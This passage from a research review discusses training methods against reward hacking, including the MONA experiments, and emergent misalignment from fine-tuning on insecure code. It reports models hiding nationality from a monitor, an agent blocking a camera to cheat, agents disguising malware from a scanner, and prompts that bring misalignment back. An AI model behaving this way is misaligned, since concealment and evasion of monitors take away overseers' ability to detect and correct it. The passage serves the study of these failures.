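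When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model with ordinary training became much less accurate. The change didn't affect the MONA model, which was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model with ordinary training still hid the nationality. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the concealment, although it failed to detect it.

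The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn this. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan a little further ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning lengths.

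These experiments were small, and the researchers designed them to encourage cheating. But they show that MONA can prevent a trick that nobody has detected, since both kinds of training used the same rewards. This is a stronger result than catching more mistakes with step labels.

MONA requires approval that doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the policy learned to signal nationality to that copy. The automatic step labels in *Math-Shepherd* similarly depend on final answers, so they don't fit MONA.

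### What overseers miss or don't understand

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. A model could also flatter a user in a single answer. Somebody still has to detect such tricks, though MONA's designers expect this to be easier than detecting long plans.

A model can also gain approval by making a bad step sound good. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model could explain each action to the overseer before receiving approval, but warn that this may make single-step tricks more likely. Explaining lets an honest model justify an unusual step, but it also gives a misleading model more opportunity to persuade the overseer. Written feedback in general has the same trade-off. Even the judges that Ye and Benton trained on critiques needed regular updates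 as the policy changed.

Someone who judges steps may also reject good ideas that they don't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because its value was hard to foresee. Such a system can still exceed human ability in other ways, since people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose harmful plans people might be unable to recognise.

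Using a detector as a training signal can make the detector less useful. Suppose an agent told to make money starts sending malware, and a scanner catches it. If training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malware so the scanner misses it. Similarly, penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

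### When bad examples teach bad behaviour

A model trained on bad examples may learn more than the particular mistakes in them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples were only about code. They called this emergent misalignment. It doesn't affect every answer, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions.

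Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The answers were identical, so the difference must have come from the requests. The researchers suggested that a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, but that giving it to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions.

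This could explain why imitating failed maths solutions did no obvious harm in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Someone who takes 25% of $80 instead of 25% of $100 has made an honest mistake, which is little evidence of their intentions. But those experiments measured only ability and did not test for misconduct.

### Marking bad text in pretraining

Developers can't avoid all bad text, because pretraining data from the internet contains falsehoods, insults and faulty code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues kept such text but had a reward model score it in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their language model learned to predict text given its score, so a user could ask for high-scoring text, much as the line "CORRECT SOLUTION" in AlphaCode's prompts asks for correct code.

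This reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts chosen to provoke it, without reducing the model's performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which has to undo habits the model has already learned. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, argues that undesirable text should stay in the training data even when developers don't want the model to produce it.

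*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a more direct warning, a special tag placed at random points throughout unsafe passages. The tag makes up 5% of the length of these passages and never appears in safe text. When the finished model writes, a search method compares possible continuations and avoids those the model predicts are likely to lead to the tag.

Bad text can also be useful without a tag. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly. They wrote more toxic text at first, but later training removed this tendency more easily. Too much toxic data seemed to reverse this benefit. One explanation is that a model must be able to recognise toxicity before training can teach it to avoid it, and the later training then marks the text as bad.

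### How well does marking work?

It seems to matter whether training data labels an example as bad or includes an innocent reason for it. The best evidence is the comparison between the two kinds of request for insecure code, because only the requests differed. But a plain warning can fail. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on false documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but training on them still increased belief in the false claims, though less than without the warning.

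Training no longer had this effect when the instructions also told the model to pretend that the documents were true. The model could then learn to repeat the claims as part of pretending, without changing what it said in other contexts. The warning alone had labelled the text as false but given the model no reason to write it.

Even a good reason may only confine bad behaviour to certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that looked safe on standard questions by adding cues that resembled the training data.

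| Training | Bad answers to standard questions | Bad answers with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chatbot answers (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% | A statement that the answer is for a class |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chatbot answers (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string |

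The second row shows a risk of relying on an innocent explanation in the training data. The explanation kept the behaviour out of ordinary conversations, but a real teacher might trigger it by accident. The same teaching data caused hardly any bad answers when used to train GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1.

A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and developers leave it out when they use the model. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant" could bring the bad behaviour back. The same instructions did not cause bad behaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

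*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness with an invented word that marks bad examples. The model behaved worse when prompts used the word in new phrases, and often when they negated it. It seems to respond more to the word itself than to the sentence's meaning. If the same happens with failure records, a model trained on records tagged "incorrect solution" might do worse at maths whenever a pupil asks it to check an incorrect solution.

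Such triggers may be partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under different prompts. The more similar the activity under a prompt was to the activity under the training instruction, the more strongly that prompt revived the bad behaviour. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test.

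The source of the bad examples matters too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did much better with its own answers, but Qwen3-32B didn't. For both DeepSeek and Qwen, misalignment increased as the training text became less like what the model would have written. People's records of their own failures may differ even more from a model's writing, so a developer who trains a model to imitate them has more reason to check for instructions that trigger misalignment.
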